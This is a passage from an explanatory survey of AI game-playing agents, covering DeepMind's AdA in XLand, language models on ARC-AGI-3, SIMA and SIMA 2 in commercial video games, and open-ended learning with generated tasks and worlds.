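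AdA's training tasks were drawn from a pool of 25 billion, generated in advance by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. Agents trained on this pool beat agents trained on 200 million tasks. The gain was larger for a bigger network, which suggests that big networks overfit a small pool. The variety of the tasks also seems to matter. When every task took place in one empty room, enlarging the network eventually lowered its score. With many different landscapes, enlarging the network helped over a wider range of sizes. However, the agents in the two settings also had different teachers, which may explain part of the difference.

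The agent's memory must let it recall a particular event from a minute or two earlier. A recurrent network compresses all past observations into one running summary, which can easily lose details. AdA instead uses a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which keeps records of many past steps and gives the most weight to the relevant ones at each new step. In a comparison of networks of equal size, a plain recurrent network failed to adapt, but adding attention over 64 stored records closed most of the gap with the Transformer.

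For the curriculum, Bauer and colleagues compared two ways of choosing tasks, plus uniform random sampling.

No-op filtering modifies the 2021 method of dynamic task generation in three ways. The control policy does nothing instead of acting at random, AdA's scores on a task must vary between attempts, and a task can pass even if AdA does worse on it than the control policy. In one of the hand-written test tasks, an agent can do worse than doing nothing because the goal is true from the start and touching the wrong object ruins it.

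Prioritised level replay keeps an archive of the 1,000 most useful tasks found so far. Ideally it would rank tasks by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score, but nobody knows the best possible score. It uses the agent's prediction error instead:

| r + γV(next) − V(now) |

Here V is the agent's estimate of its future reward, and the bars mean that only the size of the error counts. The tic-tac-toe learner's updates are driven by the same kind of error. The method averages the error over the final trial only, because errors in the first trial are normal while the agent is still exploring, but errors in the last trial suggest that there is still something to learn. One draw in five takes a task from the archive for AdA to train on. The other four take new tasks, which AdA tries without training on them. A new task enters the archive if its error is higher than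 that of the lowest-ranked task there.

Both methods far outperformed random sampling. Prioritised replay did better than no-op filtering, especially when agents had many trials. The tasks each method selected also grew harder during training, with more rules to discover, although neither method directly selects for difficulty.

A network with 265 million Transformer parameters, trained from scratch, did worse than one with 23 million. Bauer and colleagues therefore used distillation, as the XLand team had in 2021, with a small, already trained network as the teacher. With this start, the large network clearly beat the small one. Distillation helped even when the student was no larger than the teacher and the comparison included the teacher's experience. They guess that early training leaves a network with poor internal representations, which a new network can avoid by learning from a teacher.

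Larger networks scored higher after the same number of training steps, across seven sizes from 6 million to 265 million Transformer parameters. The gains were greatest on the tasks where agents did worst, and when the agents had many trials. But each step takes more computation in a larger network. With the same total computation, the smallest network can train for 97 billion steps and the largest for only 5 billion, and the network with about 57 million parameters scored best. A longer memory helped even when total computation was equal.

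Memory length and the number of training trials also limit how long AdA keeps improving. Agents trained on up to six trials stopped improving after about 13 trials. When Bauer and colleagues trained agents on up to 24 trials and quadrupled the number of steps their memory covered, the agents kept adapting in episodes of more than 30 minutes.

### AdA and human players on the same tasks

Bauer and colleagues compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-written single-player tasks. The people first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and the mechanics of XLand. Because people remember tasks they have already tried, each player attempted each task only once, with one, two, three, five or eight trials. This gave about 19 human results for each combination of task and number of trials.

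The main measure was the median last-trial score across the 30 tasks, for each number of trials. The median rose with practice for both AdA and the humans. On most individual tasks, AdA improved at least as fast as the human players, particularly over the first few trials.

AdA did not outperform human players on every task. In a task called Spacer Tool, the player has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it, so the player must push them with a third object. Human players solved this task but AdA didn't. Bauer and colleagues note that using one object to move another is extremely rare in XLand. AdA also failed a similar task in which the player must turn an object into something that is safe to carry, move it, and turn it back. Even with extra training on the test tasks, it couldn't solve either of these two. However, AdA could combine eight objects on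 top of a small plateau without knocking them off the edge, which the human players could not do even when they could read all the rules.

The heights of the two curves are hard to compare. Scores are fractions of what AdA achieved after extra training on the tasks, so a person who understood a task perfectly but moved slowly would still score low. Players also reported lag. Bauer and colleagues therefore also report each group's scores relative to its own best, which allows a comparison of how quickly the groups improve but not of how well they play. The 30 tasks were absent from the training data, but the researchers used scores on the hand-written tasks to choose their best agent's settings, which probably inflates AdA's results slightly.

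### Partners and demonstrations

A separate agent with 533 million parameters in total was trained on an equal mixture of single-player tasks and cooperative tasks, in which two players share a goal but may know different rules. The agent's training partners came from a pool of its own earlier copies. The pool started with a copy that acted at random, and a new one joined every 500 million steps.

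This agent improved with more trials on almost 90% of held-out cooperative tasks. Pairs of copies divided the work and, in one task, learned to pass objects back and forth over a wall. On 216 tasks that one player could solve alone, Bauer and colleagues found that two copies did far better than one copy with a randomly acting partner. This suggests useful cooperation, but a random partner may also do harm, for instance by triggering a rule that leads to a dead end, so the gap may overstate how much a second competent player adds.

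AdA can also learn from a demonstration. A copy of AdA with extra training controlled AdA's body for the first trial while AdA's memory recorded the view. AdA then took over for the remaining trials. Its median score was higher than without the demonstration at every number of trials, but lower than the demonstrator's. AdA had never trained on such demonstrations.

Demonstrations helped with short routes and with tasks whose solutions used one or two rules. With three or more rules, AdA usually remembered only some of them and went back to exploring. A demonstration also corrected AdA's tendency to head for a black cube on the left even when its goal was a yellow one on the right. Expert human demonstrations worked on some tasks, but they didn't help at all on the tool-use tasks, where AdA couldn't carry out the solution even after seeing it.

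### What "human-timescale" does and does not establish

Eight trials of at most 40 seconds take just over five minutes, so the title's claim is accurate in the sense that, after a few minutes on a task, AdA improves about as much as people do. The 2021 agent was much slower, needing 100 million extra steps to learn a new task.

But it covers only the time spent on the test task. The single-player version of AdA trained for 100 billion steps, or about 420 years of XLand at the speed of human play, while the humans had 23 practice tasks. Training took about five weeks on 64 of Google's specialised chips, including one week for the teacher, and AdA was still improving when training stopped.

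AdA had practised on tasks drawn from the same generator as the 1,000 test tasks, with the same twelve kinds of object and four relations. People also brought decades of experience, but it was mostly of other things, and they had to work out how it applied.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how efficiently AI systems learn new tasks, argues that a system trained on enough tasks from one space may no longer need to adapt when it meets another task from that space. The strongest form of this argument does not apply to AdA, which can't know in advance which pair of objects makes the cube, and whose scores rise as it finds out. But a weaker form does apply, because the 420 years of training may have taught AdA how to look for hidden rules in XLand, by bringing objects together and watching what happens, and not how to investigate an unfamiliar situation in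 general. Its failures with tools fit this reading, because the usual methods backfire there. Measuring how many minutes AdA needs to learn a game from outside XLand would settle the matter, but Bauer and colleagues did not run that test.

### Reproducing AdA in the open

DeepMind never released XLand, so outside researchers couldn't run this test either. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) built an open substitute, *XLand-MiniGrid*, a flat grid world with production rules, hidden goals and dead ends that runs at millions of steps per second on a single graphics processor. They trained a simple meta-RL agent on it, much smaller than AdA. After a trillion steps, ten times AdA's training, the agent still performed well below the best possible on the most varied set of tasks. In another experiment they left some types of goal out of training, and the agent did much worse on those goals,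 even in the simplest set of tasks. This supports the suspicion that meta-RL agents adapt mainly within the range of tasks they trained on, although a larger network with AdA's curriculum might have done better.

AdA learned to adapt by trial and error over its own episodes. Algorithm distillation, an alternative that seems to need less computation, trains a Transformer to imitate another agent's learning. Researchers record an ordinary RL agent's whole training run on a task, then train the Transformer to predict each next action from the record so far. Because the agent improves over the course of the record, a Transformer that continues the record should improve too. *XLand-100B* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2024) used 50,000 GPU hours to record such histories for nearly 30,000 grid-world tasks. Standard methods trained on this data still struggled with new and varied tasks.

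Small problems are much easier. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) reports a model that solves unseen grid puzzles in far fewer episodes than Q-learning, the classic method that DQN extended. Researchers call this kind of learning in-context reinforcement learning. It has worked well in small task spaces and, with DeepMind's resources, in one large one.

### Language models that work out a game as they play

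By 2026 the strongest agents that learned games without changing their weights were general-purpose language models, not agents trained from scratch on a family of games. *ARC-AGI-3* tests this ability with turn-based puzzles on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, and the player gets no instructions. AdA always receives its goal, even when the rules are hidden, but an ARC-AGI-3 player has to discover both. Human testers could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

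*VISTA* (2026) explains that an agent earns full credit for a level if it uses as many actions as a first-time human player, less if it uses more, and nothing if it doesn't finish. The score therefore rewards learning quickly and doesn't count the time a model spends thinking between moves.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose within months, partly because of memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when the surrounding software kept the model's earlier reasoning and compressed long histories instead of losing them. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that this newer model scored 62.7% with a standard harness, which passes along only the notes the model chooses to keep. With the same weights and a harness that preserves its reasoning between moves,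 it scored 99.9%. Memory had also mattered in AdA's experiments, where a plain recurrent network couldn't adapt and a longer memory improved the results.

ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after publication, so the finer comparisons are less reliable than the overall scores. But scores are clearly rising. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, again with special software around it, and an open system that runs offline won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%.

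*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and language models learn the rules of new games. The study recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, and compared the recordings with the written reasoning of language-model agents. Both groups tested hypotheses and drew on familiar games. One person took an object for a teleporting pipe from *Super Mario*, then dropped the idea when it didn't work. People more often explored without a particular hypothesis. They also tended to describe mechanisms loosely, saying for example that an enemy "follows" them, while a model might write down the enemy's exact route and timing.

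Some of the models' learning may be less like reinforcement learning than it appears. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) examines the simplest approach, giving a language model the raw text of its past attempts with their rewards, and argues that the model mostly imitates those attempts. An agent that only imitated would struggle with the three spheres, where a failed first attempt is useful because it shows what not to copy.

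One remedy is to train language models as DeepMind trained AdA. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains a model on several consecutive episodes of the same task, keeping all earlier episodes in its context. Another remedy is to update the model's weights on the new task. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compared these approaches on four benchmarks. Learning from retained experience brought the largest gain of any single method, but combining it with further reinforcement learning on the new task gave the best results.

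## SIMA and SIMA 2: following ordinary-language instructions in commercial games

AdA and the earlier XLand agents played only in a world that DeepMind had built, and they could not take goals in English. Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024) introduced SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent), which played commercial video games and took its goals in ordinary English.

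In November 2025, Google DeepMind replaced SIMA with SIMA 2, which succeeds about twice as often. SIMA 2 kept SIMA's controls, most of its games and its way of collecting data, but the approach is easier to understand from the original agent.

### From reward to imitation

XLand's simulator could reward an agent at every step because it could check whether the goal was satisfied. Instructions in ordinary English have no such built-in check. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot" and "see if you can jump over this chasm", and no commercial game records whether the player has done either.

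Trial and error would also have been slow. Each copy of a commercial game needs its own graphics processor and runs in real time, so the team couldn't run the hundreds or thousands of copies at once that RL projects often depend on.

SIMA instead learned by behavioural cloning, which means copying recorded human play. At each recorded moment the network sees what the player saw, along with the instruction, and predicts what the player did next. In its standard form, the method adjusts the weights θ to reduce

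−log π_θ(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, g)

averaged over all the recordings. Here o₁ to oₜ are the screen images so far, g is the instruction, and aₜ is the player's actual key press or mouse movement. If the player pressed the key for walking forward and the network had given that key a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. If the network had given it only 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3.

This formula does not take into account whether anyone achieved the goal. Abi Raad and colleagues found that, beyond the most basic skills, how accurately an agent predicted human actions was at best weakly related to how well it carried out instructions, so they had to test agents by having them play. AlphaStar was trained first by imitation and then by playing to win, but SIMA had no such second stage.

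### One interface for every game

SIMA received screen images and a typed instruction, and it produced key presses and mouse movements. It had no access to the game's source code, score or object positions.

Restricting SIMA to the screen, keyboard and mouse made learning harder, but it saved the team a lot of work because, unlike AlphaZero, SIMA needed no new inputs or outputs for each added game. Recordings of people playing were well suited as training data because people use the same interface. The restriction also didn't limit what the agent might eventually do, since human players do everything through those controls.

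AlphaZero can search ahead while the board stays unchanged, but SIMA's games keep running, so the image that prompted an action is out of date by the time the action reaches the game. Abi Raad and colleagues trained the network to predict actions shifted in time relative to the image, so that it learned to allow for the delay. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, called real-time play from images alone "hard mode" when commenting on SIMA 2 in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

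### The games and the recordings

Eight studios let Google DeepMind use nine of their games. In No Man's Sky, the player flies between planets and gathers resources. Satisfactory is about building factories, Valheim is a survival game with a Norse setting, and in Goat Simulator 3 the player is a goat that licks and headbutts things. The team added four simpler research environments, including the Construction Lab, where the agent builds with connecting blocks. The team chose only 3D games with a first-person or over-the-shoulder view and avoided games with extreme violence.

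XLand's billions of games all shared the same physics and objects, while SIMA's roughly one dozen environments had little in common except that the player moves a body through a 3D space.

The team paid people to play and collected their instructions in two ways. Some played freely, then watched the recording and wrote instructions that would have led to what they did. Others worked in pairs, with one person instructing the other while both watched the same screen. Only the paired recordings show people acting on instructions, as the agent must. A player who picks up a rock and later labels the clip "pick up the rock" was not following an instruction at the time.

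Abi Raad and colleagues focused on short tasks that take less than about ten seconds, reasoning that a user could combine them into longer ones. They hoped later agents could follow instructions such as "Find resources and build a camp".

### How SIMA turned a sentence into key presses

SIMA's network combined parts trained from scratch with two vision models already trained on large amounts of internet data. One matches details of images to text, and the other predicts the next frames of a video. The team trained both further on game footage. Another component kept a memory of recent moments, and a final policy network produced the next eight actions at a time. During training, the network also predicted whether it had completed its goal.

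An agent that copies people can easily learn to ignore the instruction. If players who stand next to a tree usually chop it down, then chopping is a good guess whatever the sentence says. To counter this, the researchers ran the trained policy twice at every step, with the instruction and without it, and exaggerated the difference:

π_CFG = π(image, language) + λ [π(image, language) − π(image, ·)]

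The quantities are the scores the network gives each action before converting them into probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the exaggeration. The technique, called classifier-free guidance, comes from image generators.

Suppose the agent is beside a tree and the instruction is "go to the ship". With invented numbers, chopping scores 2.0 without the instruction and 1.5 with it, while walking scores 1.0 without it and 1.4 with it. Chopping still has the higher score with the instruction. SIMA then takes the change in each score, multiplies it by λ, and adds it to the score with the instruction. With λ set to 1, chopping falls to 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 and walking rises to 1.4 + 0.4 = 1.8, so the agent walks. In three research environments, SIMA did noticeably worse without this step, though it still responded somewhat to its instructions.

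### What SIMA could do in 2024

Abi Raad and colleagues tested SIMA on 1,485 tasks in seven of its environments. The research environments could report success directly. In No Man's Sky and Valheim, software read the on-screen messages that appear when a player collects something or opens a menu. For many other tasks, people who had played the game for at least 16 hours judged videos of the agent, typically with five judges per video. The team told them to fail any attempt in which the agent did something irrelevant before completing the task.

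The tests also had to check that the agent was using the instructions, because an agent can guess what to do in a scene that contains only a knife, a carrot and a cutting board. The researchers therefore used scenes in which several instructions made sense, and in many of the research tasks, touching the wrong object meant immediate failure. A version of SIMA trained without language behaved sensibly but aimlessly, for example gathering resources when the task was to walk somewhere.

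To test whether training on many games helps an agent in each one, the researchers trained a specialist agent for each environment on that environment's recordings alone. SIMA averaged 167% of the specialist's performance and did better than the specialist in all seven environments. If a specialist completed 30 of 100 tasks, 167% of that would be about 50.

Each of these specialists had the same design as SIMA but trained only on the recordings the team happened to have for one game. AlphaStar, by contrast, was a single-game agent with a whole laboratory's effort behind it. There were so few recordings of Goat Simulator 3 that the researchers cut that specialist's training short to stop it overfitting. The result shows that recordings of other games are valuable when recordings of the target game are scarce. SIMA's developers didn't test how a generalist compares with a specialist that has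 all the training it can use.

To measure performance on unseen games, the team trained agents on all the environments but one and tested each on the one it had missed. On Google DeepMind's chart, these agents reach roughly 90% of the specialists' performance. That figure overstates how close SIMA comes to an agent trained on the game, because the agent without language scored just above 30% on the same scale, so a good part of any score comes from plausible behaviour. The unseen-game agents were good at skills that most games share, such as going down a hill or grabbing an object of a named colour with the left mouse button, while the specialists were good at skills peculiar to their game.

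The vision models had been trained on footage from some of the games that were supposed to be new, but not on any from Goat Simulator 3. There, the agent that had not trained on the game still performed about as well as the specialist. SIMA's basic skills therefore carried over, but learning a game's distinctive features still required recordings of that game.

SIMA performed much worse than people. On a separate set of tasks in No Man's Sky, experienced players succeeded 60% of the time, SIMA 34% and the agent without language 11%. The human score is low partly because the judges were strict. For example, some players told to recharge the mining beam opened the starship's menu first, and the judges, who didn't know they were watching people, marked this as a failure.

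### Putting Gemini inside the agent

SIMA learned language entirely from the instructions in its recordings, so it could only follow instructions that used the same vocabulary. It couldn't reply or reason in words before acting. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) replaced the whole design with a single Gemini model already trained on huge amounts of text and images.

SIMA 2 is built on Flash-Lite, a small and fast version of Gemini, because it must respond quickly in games that run in real time. It is a vision-language-action model, meaning that it was pretrained on images and text and then trained further to output actions. It writes its actions as text in a fixed format, which a simple program converts into mouse clicks, mouse movements and presses of any of 96 keyboard keys. It can also write private reasoning or a message to the user, and at each step it chooses which of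 these to produce. All of this output goes into the same history as the images and instructions, so the model can take its earlier reasoning into account.

SIMA 2's training had two stages, and the first was imitation, as with the original SIMA in 2024. Most of the data was human play, which the team cut into clips with one instruction each. They mixed in Gemini's ordinary training data so that the model would keep its vision, dialogue and reasoning abilities while it learned to play.

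Recordings of people playing don't show what the players were thinking, so a model trained only on them would have no examples of how to get from a sentence, through reasoning, to a key press. The team made such examples by taking a fairly small number of good clips and using Gemini Pro, a larger model, to add reasoning and dialogue that fit the screen and the player's actions. Bolton and colleagues call this bridge data. Some examples show a player correcting a mistake, remembering something or following a chain of instructions. Others show a player standing still after finishing, because the agent has to learn when to do nothing.

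The reasoning in the bridge data is therefore Gemini Pro's reconstruction of why someone might have acted as the player did. The player may have had another reason, or none. This probably matters little for training, as long as the reasoning fits the action.

The second stage added reinforcement learning, which SIMA had not used. Each practice task consisted of a saved game, an instruction and a function that checked for success, and the agent earned a reward when the check passed. Players came up with some tasks by exploring from random starting points. The researchers found others by running the checking functions over all their recordings. Wherever a check passed, a person had just achieved something, and the researchers could pair that moment with a saved game close to it. They dropped any task that people couldn't finish in the time allowed. The agent also earned rewards for correctly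 answering questions about what was on the screen.

This worked only for instructions whose completion a program can check, and only in the games SIMA 2 trained on. For instructions that a program can't check, such as making a pile of rocks to mark a spot, SIMA 2 still depends on imitation and on Gemini's existing knowledge.

### "Go to the house colored like a ripe tomato"

Bolton and colleagues gave SIMA 2 this instruction on a street of houses. They report its reasoning and reply, and that it went to the right house. The key presses and the later rows of the table below are inferred from how the interface works.

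| Moment | What SIMA 2 receives | What SIMA 2 puts out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The instruction and recent images of the street | Reasoning: a ripe tomato is red, so the target is the red house down the street on the right |
| 2 | The same, plus its own reasoning | A reply to the user, then keys to walk and a mouse movement to turn right |
| 3 | New images in which the red house is closer | More walking, with small corrections |
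| 4 | An image with the red house directly ahead | No key presses, and perhaps a message that it has arrived |

SIMA 2 gets the fact that ripe tomatoes are red from Gemini's pretraining. It learns from the bridge data to write down which object the user means before moving, and it learns to walk from human play. An XLand agent can pursue "near the red house" only if somebody has already written the goal that way, whereas SIMA 2 has to work out the goal from the user's sentence.

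The same knowledge lets SIMA 2 follow instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its game recordings were in English. It chops down a tree when the user sends emojis of an axe and a tree, and it can act on a sketch drawn over the game image. When a user in No Man's Sky asked what some egg-shaped objects were made of, SIMA 2 walked over, read the text that appeared on screen and answered that they were plants containing carbon.

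These are single demonstrations that the researchers chose. They show that SIMA 2 can handle instructions SIMA couldn't represent, but not how often it succeeds. Bolton and colleagues report success rates only for the agent as a whole, so it is unclear how much the written reasoning contributes.

### Three ways to judge success, and a rule about stopping

The SIMA 2 tests use the same three kinds of judgement as the 2024 tests. In the research environments and in Minecraft, software checks the true state of the game, such as whether the agent has lifted the cube. In commercial games, programs look for text or colours on the screen and for particular key presses. Where neither method is possible, five people watch the video and judge whether the agent succeeded. Human judgement covers the widest range of instructions but is the most expensive, while the automatic checks are cheaper but miss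 anything that doesn't show on the screen.

An agent can pass an automatic check by accident. One that wanders aimlessly in Valheim will eventually pick up some wood, and a program that looks for the message "wood" will count this as success. Bolton and colleagues made three changes to rule this out. For suitable tasks, the message now has to stay on the screen for several seconds, which favours an agent that pauses when it has finished. In some tasks, the agent fails if it performs more than a set number of actions after completing the goal. They also used many more chains of instructions, in which the agent succeeds only if it completes every step. An agent that completes each step 80% of the time would complete a chain of three only about half the time.

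Stopping is also relevant to the doubt about the XLand agent that shuffled cubes until the arrangement was right. An agent that keeps still once a task is done has at least recognised that it is done, and a user can then give it the next instruction without the agent undoing its work. But the rule applies only to some tasks, and SIMA 2's training included clips of players standing still, so the rule partly measures how well the agent learned to stop.

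### Results in familiar games

SIMA 2 completed 65% of its tasks in the games it had trained on, against 31% for SIMA and 71% for human players, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025). The 31% is not comparable with SIMA's 34% from 2024, because the team retested SIMA on a larger and much harder set of tasks, according to Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025). Bolton and colleagues found that SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA's success rate whether programs or people judged the results, so the gain is unlikely to come from a quirk of one method.

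The human players had considerable experience of the games and worked under the same time limits as the agents. Some limits were as short as three seconds, and people often ran out of time because they weren't paying attention at the start, or because of lag and fiddly controls. They did better without the limits. SIMA 2 therefore comes close to experienced players at short, clearly stated tasks done quickly. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) credits it with "human-like play" across its games, but the tests support that only for tasks of this kind, not for playing a whole game.

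SIMA 2 nearly matched people at using machines, talking to characters and handling objects, but it did less well at gathering resources and struggled with combat. To hunt a deer in Valheim, for example, the player has to approach from downwind in a crouch and strike quickly. If the deer bolts, the chase takes split-second decisions and some luck. People also found combat hard, but they improved substantially when they had more time. Extra time would probably help an agent less if its trouble is aiming and reacting.

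These tasks started from saved games that SIMA 2 hadn't seen, but the menus, items and rules were familiar. They measure skill in known games more than the ability to play new ones.

### Results in games SIMA 2 had never played

Bolton and colleagues tested SIMA 2 on two games from which it had no training recordings. One was ASKA, a Viking survival game in which the player builds a village and gives its inhabitants jobs. It was released in June 2024, so Gemini's training data was less likely to cover it than older games. The other was Minecraft, which people have written about extensively, and which partly tested whether Gemini's knowledge from text would help SIMA 2 play.

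Bolton and colleagues tested both agents on 50 types of task from MineDojo, a collection of Minecraft challenges with built-in success checks, trying each from 15 different starting positions. SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 types, such as harvesting coal or fighting a zombie, while SIMA completed only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. The researchers suspect that SIMA was confused by Minecraft's blocky look and lacked the necessary knowledge of the game. The count of 26 does not measure how reliably SIMA 2 completed each type of task.

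In ASKA, SIMA could do little more than open the map or pick up something right beside it. It failed when told to find a campfire, although it had encountered campfires in other games. SIMA 2 said it would look around, saw a possible campfire in the distance, went to check, and reported that it had found one. It could also navigate menus it had never seen by reading the buttons.

For comparison, the team recruited people who played video games but had never played Minecraft or ASKA. The team gave them written instructions on the controls and basic rules, and counted only their first attempts. They succeeded on about 19% of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of the ASKA tasks. Bolton and colleagues conclude that SIMA 2's initial ability in a new game is approaching a person's.

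They also warn against reading too much into the comparison, because people more often failed by running out of time, while the agent more often failed by looking for things in the wrong way. The samples are small, with 16 tasks for Minecraft and 25 for ASKA, so the human scores of 19% and 32% amount to about three and eight tasks. An agent that scores close to those figures still fails most of the time.

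A more serious problem is that people perform worst on their first attempts. Bolton and colleagues had to use first attempts because a human player learns a new game's mechanics and layout within two or three tasks. The comparison therefore leaves out this rapid learning, which AdA was designed to achieve. A person who fails a simple task may well manage much harder ones two hours later. SIMA 2's short memory leaves little room for such learning while its weights stay fixed. It can improve in a new game by practising tasks that another Gemini model sets and marks, but that changes its weights.

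"Never played" also means something different for a Gemini model than it did for the XLand agents. SIMA 2 had never pressed a key in Minecraft, but its pretraining gave it a good idea of what cobblestone is and what a skeleton will do. That knowledge wasn't enough by itself, since Gemini models without the game training failed nearly all the tasks in the other games. SIMA 2 adds practice at playing games to this general knowledge, and people rely on the same combination when they start a new game.

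Two other trials were not scored. In The Gunk, a story-driven game about clearing slime from a planet with a suction device, SIMA 2 worked out from the words ABSORB and HOLD on the screen that it had to keep the left mouse button pressed. It got through the first 15 to 20 minutes, and the team stopped there. A person supplied the plan by giving it one instruction after another throughout. SIMA 2 also found its way to named landmarks in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, a world model that produces the next image of an environment in response to each action. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) has since announced a successor to Genie 3.

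### Gemini Pro as the one giving instructions

A larger model can partly take over the job the person did in The Gunk. SIMA 2 has to be small to be fast, so Bolton and colleagues paired it with Gemini Pro, which reasons better but more slowly. At regular intervals, Gemini Pro looks at the recent video and sends SIMA 2 an instruction in ordinary English. It also writes a short summary of the situation to read next time, which lets the pair keep track of events from long before the images SIMA 2 can still see.

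In one demonstration, the user supplied a diagram of how to build a campfire. Together, the two models read the diagram, gathered wood and stone, opened the build menu, chose the campfire and placed it, and told the user at each stage what came next.

Another began with the instruction to do the opposite of everything the user asked from then on. The agent went left when told to go right, equipped the item with the highest key number when told to equip the one with the lowest, and kept the inventory open when told to close it. SIMA 2 alone usually acts on the latest instruction, so it would have trouble following a rule given several instructions earlier. Here Gemini Pro remembered the rule and gave SIMA 2 instructions it could carry out directly. The pair also played a guessing game in which the agent explored the world and asked questions to find out which object the user had in mind.

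Because Gemini directs SIMA 2 in ordinary sentences, the team can swap in a better Gemini without retraining the part that moves the character. SIMA 2 already takes instructions from people in this form, so it needs no changes to take them from another model. But the evidence is again a few successful examples, with no measurement of how often the pair fails or how much better it does than SIMA 2 alone.

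### Where SIMA 2 falls short

Bolton and colleagues acknowledge several remaining problems with SIMA 2. It has trouble with very long tasks that require many steps of reasoning and checking whether it has reached its goal. It remembers only a short stretch of play, is still imprecise with the keyboard and mouse, and sometimes misreads complicated 3D scenes.

SIMA 2's memory is short because it plays in real time. Each extra minute of video it keeps in memory gives it more to process before it can act, and the game continues in the meantime. Agents that don't play from the screen can avoid this problem. The agents in Faldor, Singh and Raileanu's *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) acted through programs, so they could think while one ran, but they could not have played a game that lacked a software library for such programs. SIMA 2 can at least attempt any game that a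 person can play with a keyboard and mouse.

Google DeepMind released SIMA 2 only as a limited research preview, to a small group of academics and game developers. The team hopes to use what it has learned in robots. Frederic Besse, an engineer on the project, told reporters that a robot needs both a high-level understanding of what to do and control over its joints and wheels. SIMA 2 addresses only the first, and its actions are limited to keyboard and mouse controls. Togelius was open to the idea of applying this work to robots but said the real world is harder than video games in some ways and easier in others.

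The next testing ground is EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players have shared one universe since 2003. Moufarek and Bolton describe a partnership with its developer, Fenris Creations, that will begin on an offline copy, away from real players. They want agents that can learn new skills without losing old ones, remember far more than fits in a model's context, and plan over weeks, months or years. By contrast, the tests SIMA 2 did well on required it to follow an instruction, in some cases within three seconds.

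## Agents that practise on tasks and worlds made by other models

Turning Gemini into a game player relied almost entirely on people, who played the games, wrote the instructions, suggested practice tasks and programmed the checks for success. Each new game needs more of this work, and the agent stops improving when people stop providing it. Bolton and colleagues point out that other agents of this type have the same limitation, because their developers train them on a fixed set of demonstrations.

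The alternative is open-ended learning, in which new tasks keep arriving during training and there is no final task. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, defines an open-ended system as one that continuously generates novel and learnable challenges. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) adds that the agent must adapt promptly to any situation in its domain. That domain can be narrow, so an agent trained this way may still know only one kind of world.

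### Where the tasks and the scores come from

Open-ended learning needs a supply of new tasks and a way to score an attempt at any of them. AlphaZero had both in chess, because it played against itself. Its opponent improved as it did, so the games stayed challenging, and the rules determined the result. An open world like Valheim has no such opponent and no final score.

XLand's simulator could score every task because the goals came from a fixed set of predicates, but those predicates couldn't describe a task such as building a tower. A language model can propose that task, or almost any other, in plain English. Widening the range of tasks this way makes scoring harder, because no simulator comes with a definition of a good tower.

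*OMNI* (2023) uses a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data, to choose tasks that are interesting as well as learnable. A program can use the agent's success rate to estimate whether a task is learnable, but a learnable task can still be pointless. For example, an agent that can chop a tree from the left will quickly learn to chop it from the right. A person would consider these the same task, and a foundation model has learned some of that judgement from human writing.

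*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) argued that OMNI and all earlier open-ended systems chose from a narrow range of environments. It instead writes environments as program code, which can describe far more kinds of world, and adds a success detector meant to work for any task the system proposes.

### The argument for generated worlds

The computer scientist Jeff Clune, who later co-authored SIMA 2, argued in 2019 that AI systems should generate the environments in which other AI systems learn. An agent can keep learning only while it encounters something new, and a hand-built collection of environments eventually runs out. Clune therefore wanted agents to learn in a "Darwin-complete" space, which includes every type of environment. Nobody could program such a space piece by piece, but as Bolton and colleagues summarise the argument, a neural network could supply it by acting as a universal world model.

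Google DeepMind also had a practical reason to want generated worlds. When it announced the world model Genie 2, it described a shortage of rich and varied training environments as the traditional bottleneck for general agents that act in 3D worlds (Google DeepMind, 2024). *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) proposed combining world models with learned reward models, which would do the scoring. The combination could generate tasks in far larger and more realistic worlds than existing ones. The paper suggests that, at sufficient scale, this might produce agents with a superhuman ability to adapt to unseen tasks.

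A world model can't produce every world, only those it has learned to simulate. If its training data included little footage of locks, the locks in its worlds may not work like real ones. Even a model that could produce every useful world could also produce vastly more useless ones, so the system would still need a way to pick worthwhile worlds, just as OMNI needed a way to pick worthwhile tasks.

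### How SIMA 2 practises

In SIMA 2's practice loop, one Gemini model sets the tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model judges the attempts. SIMA 2 is also built on Gemini.

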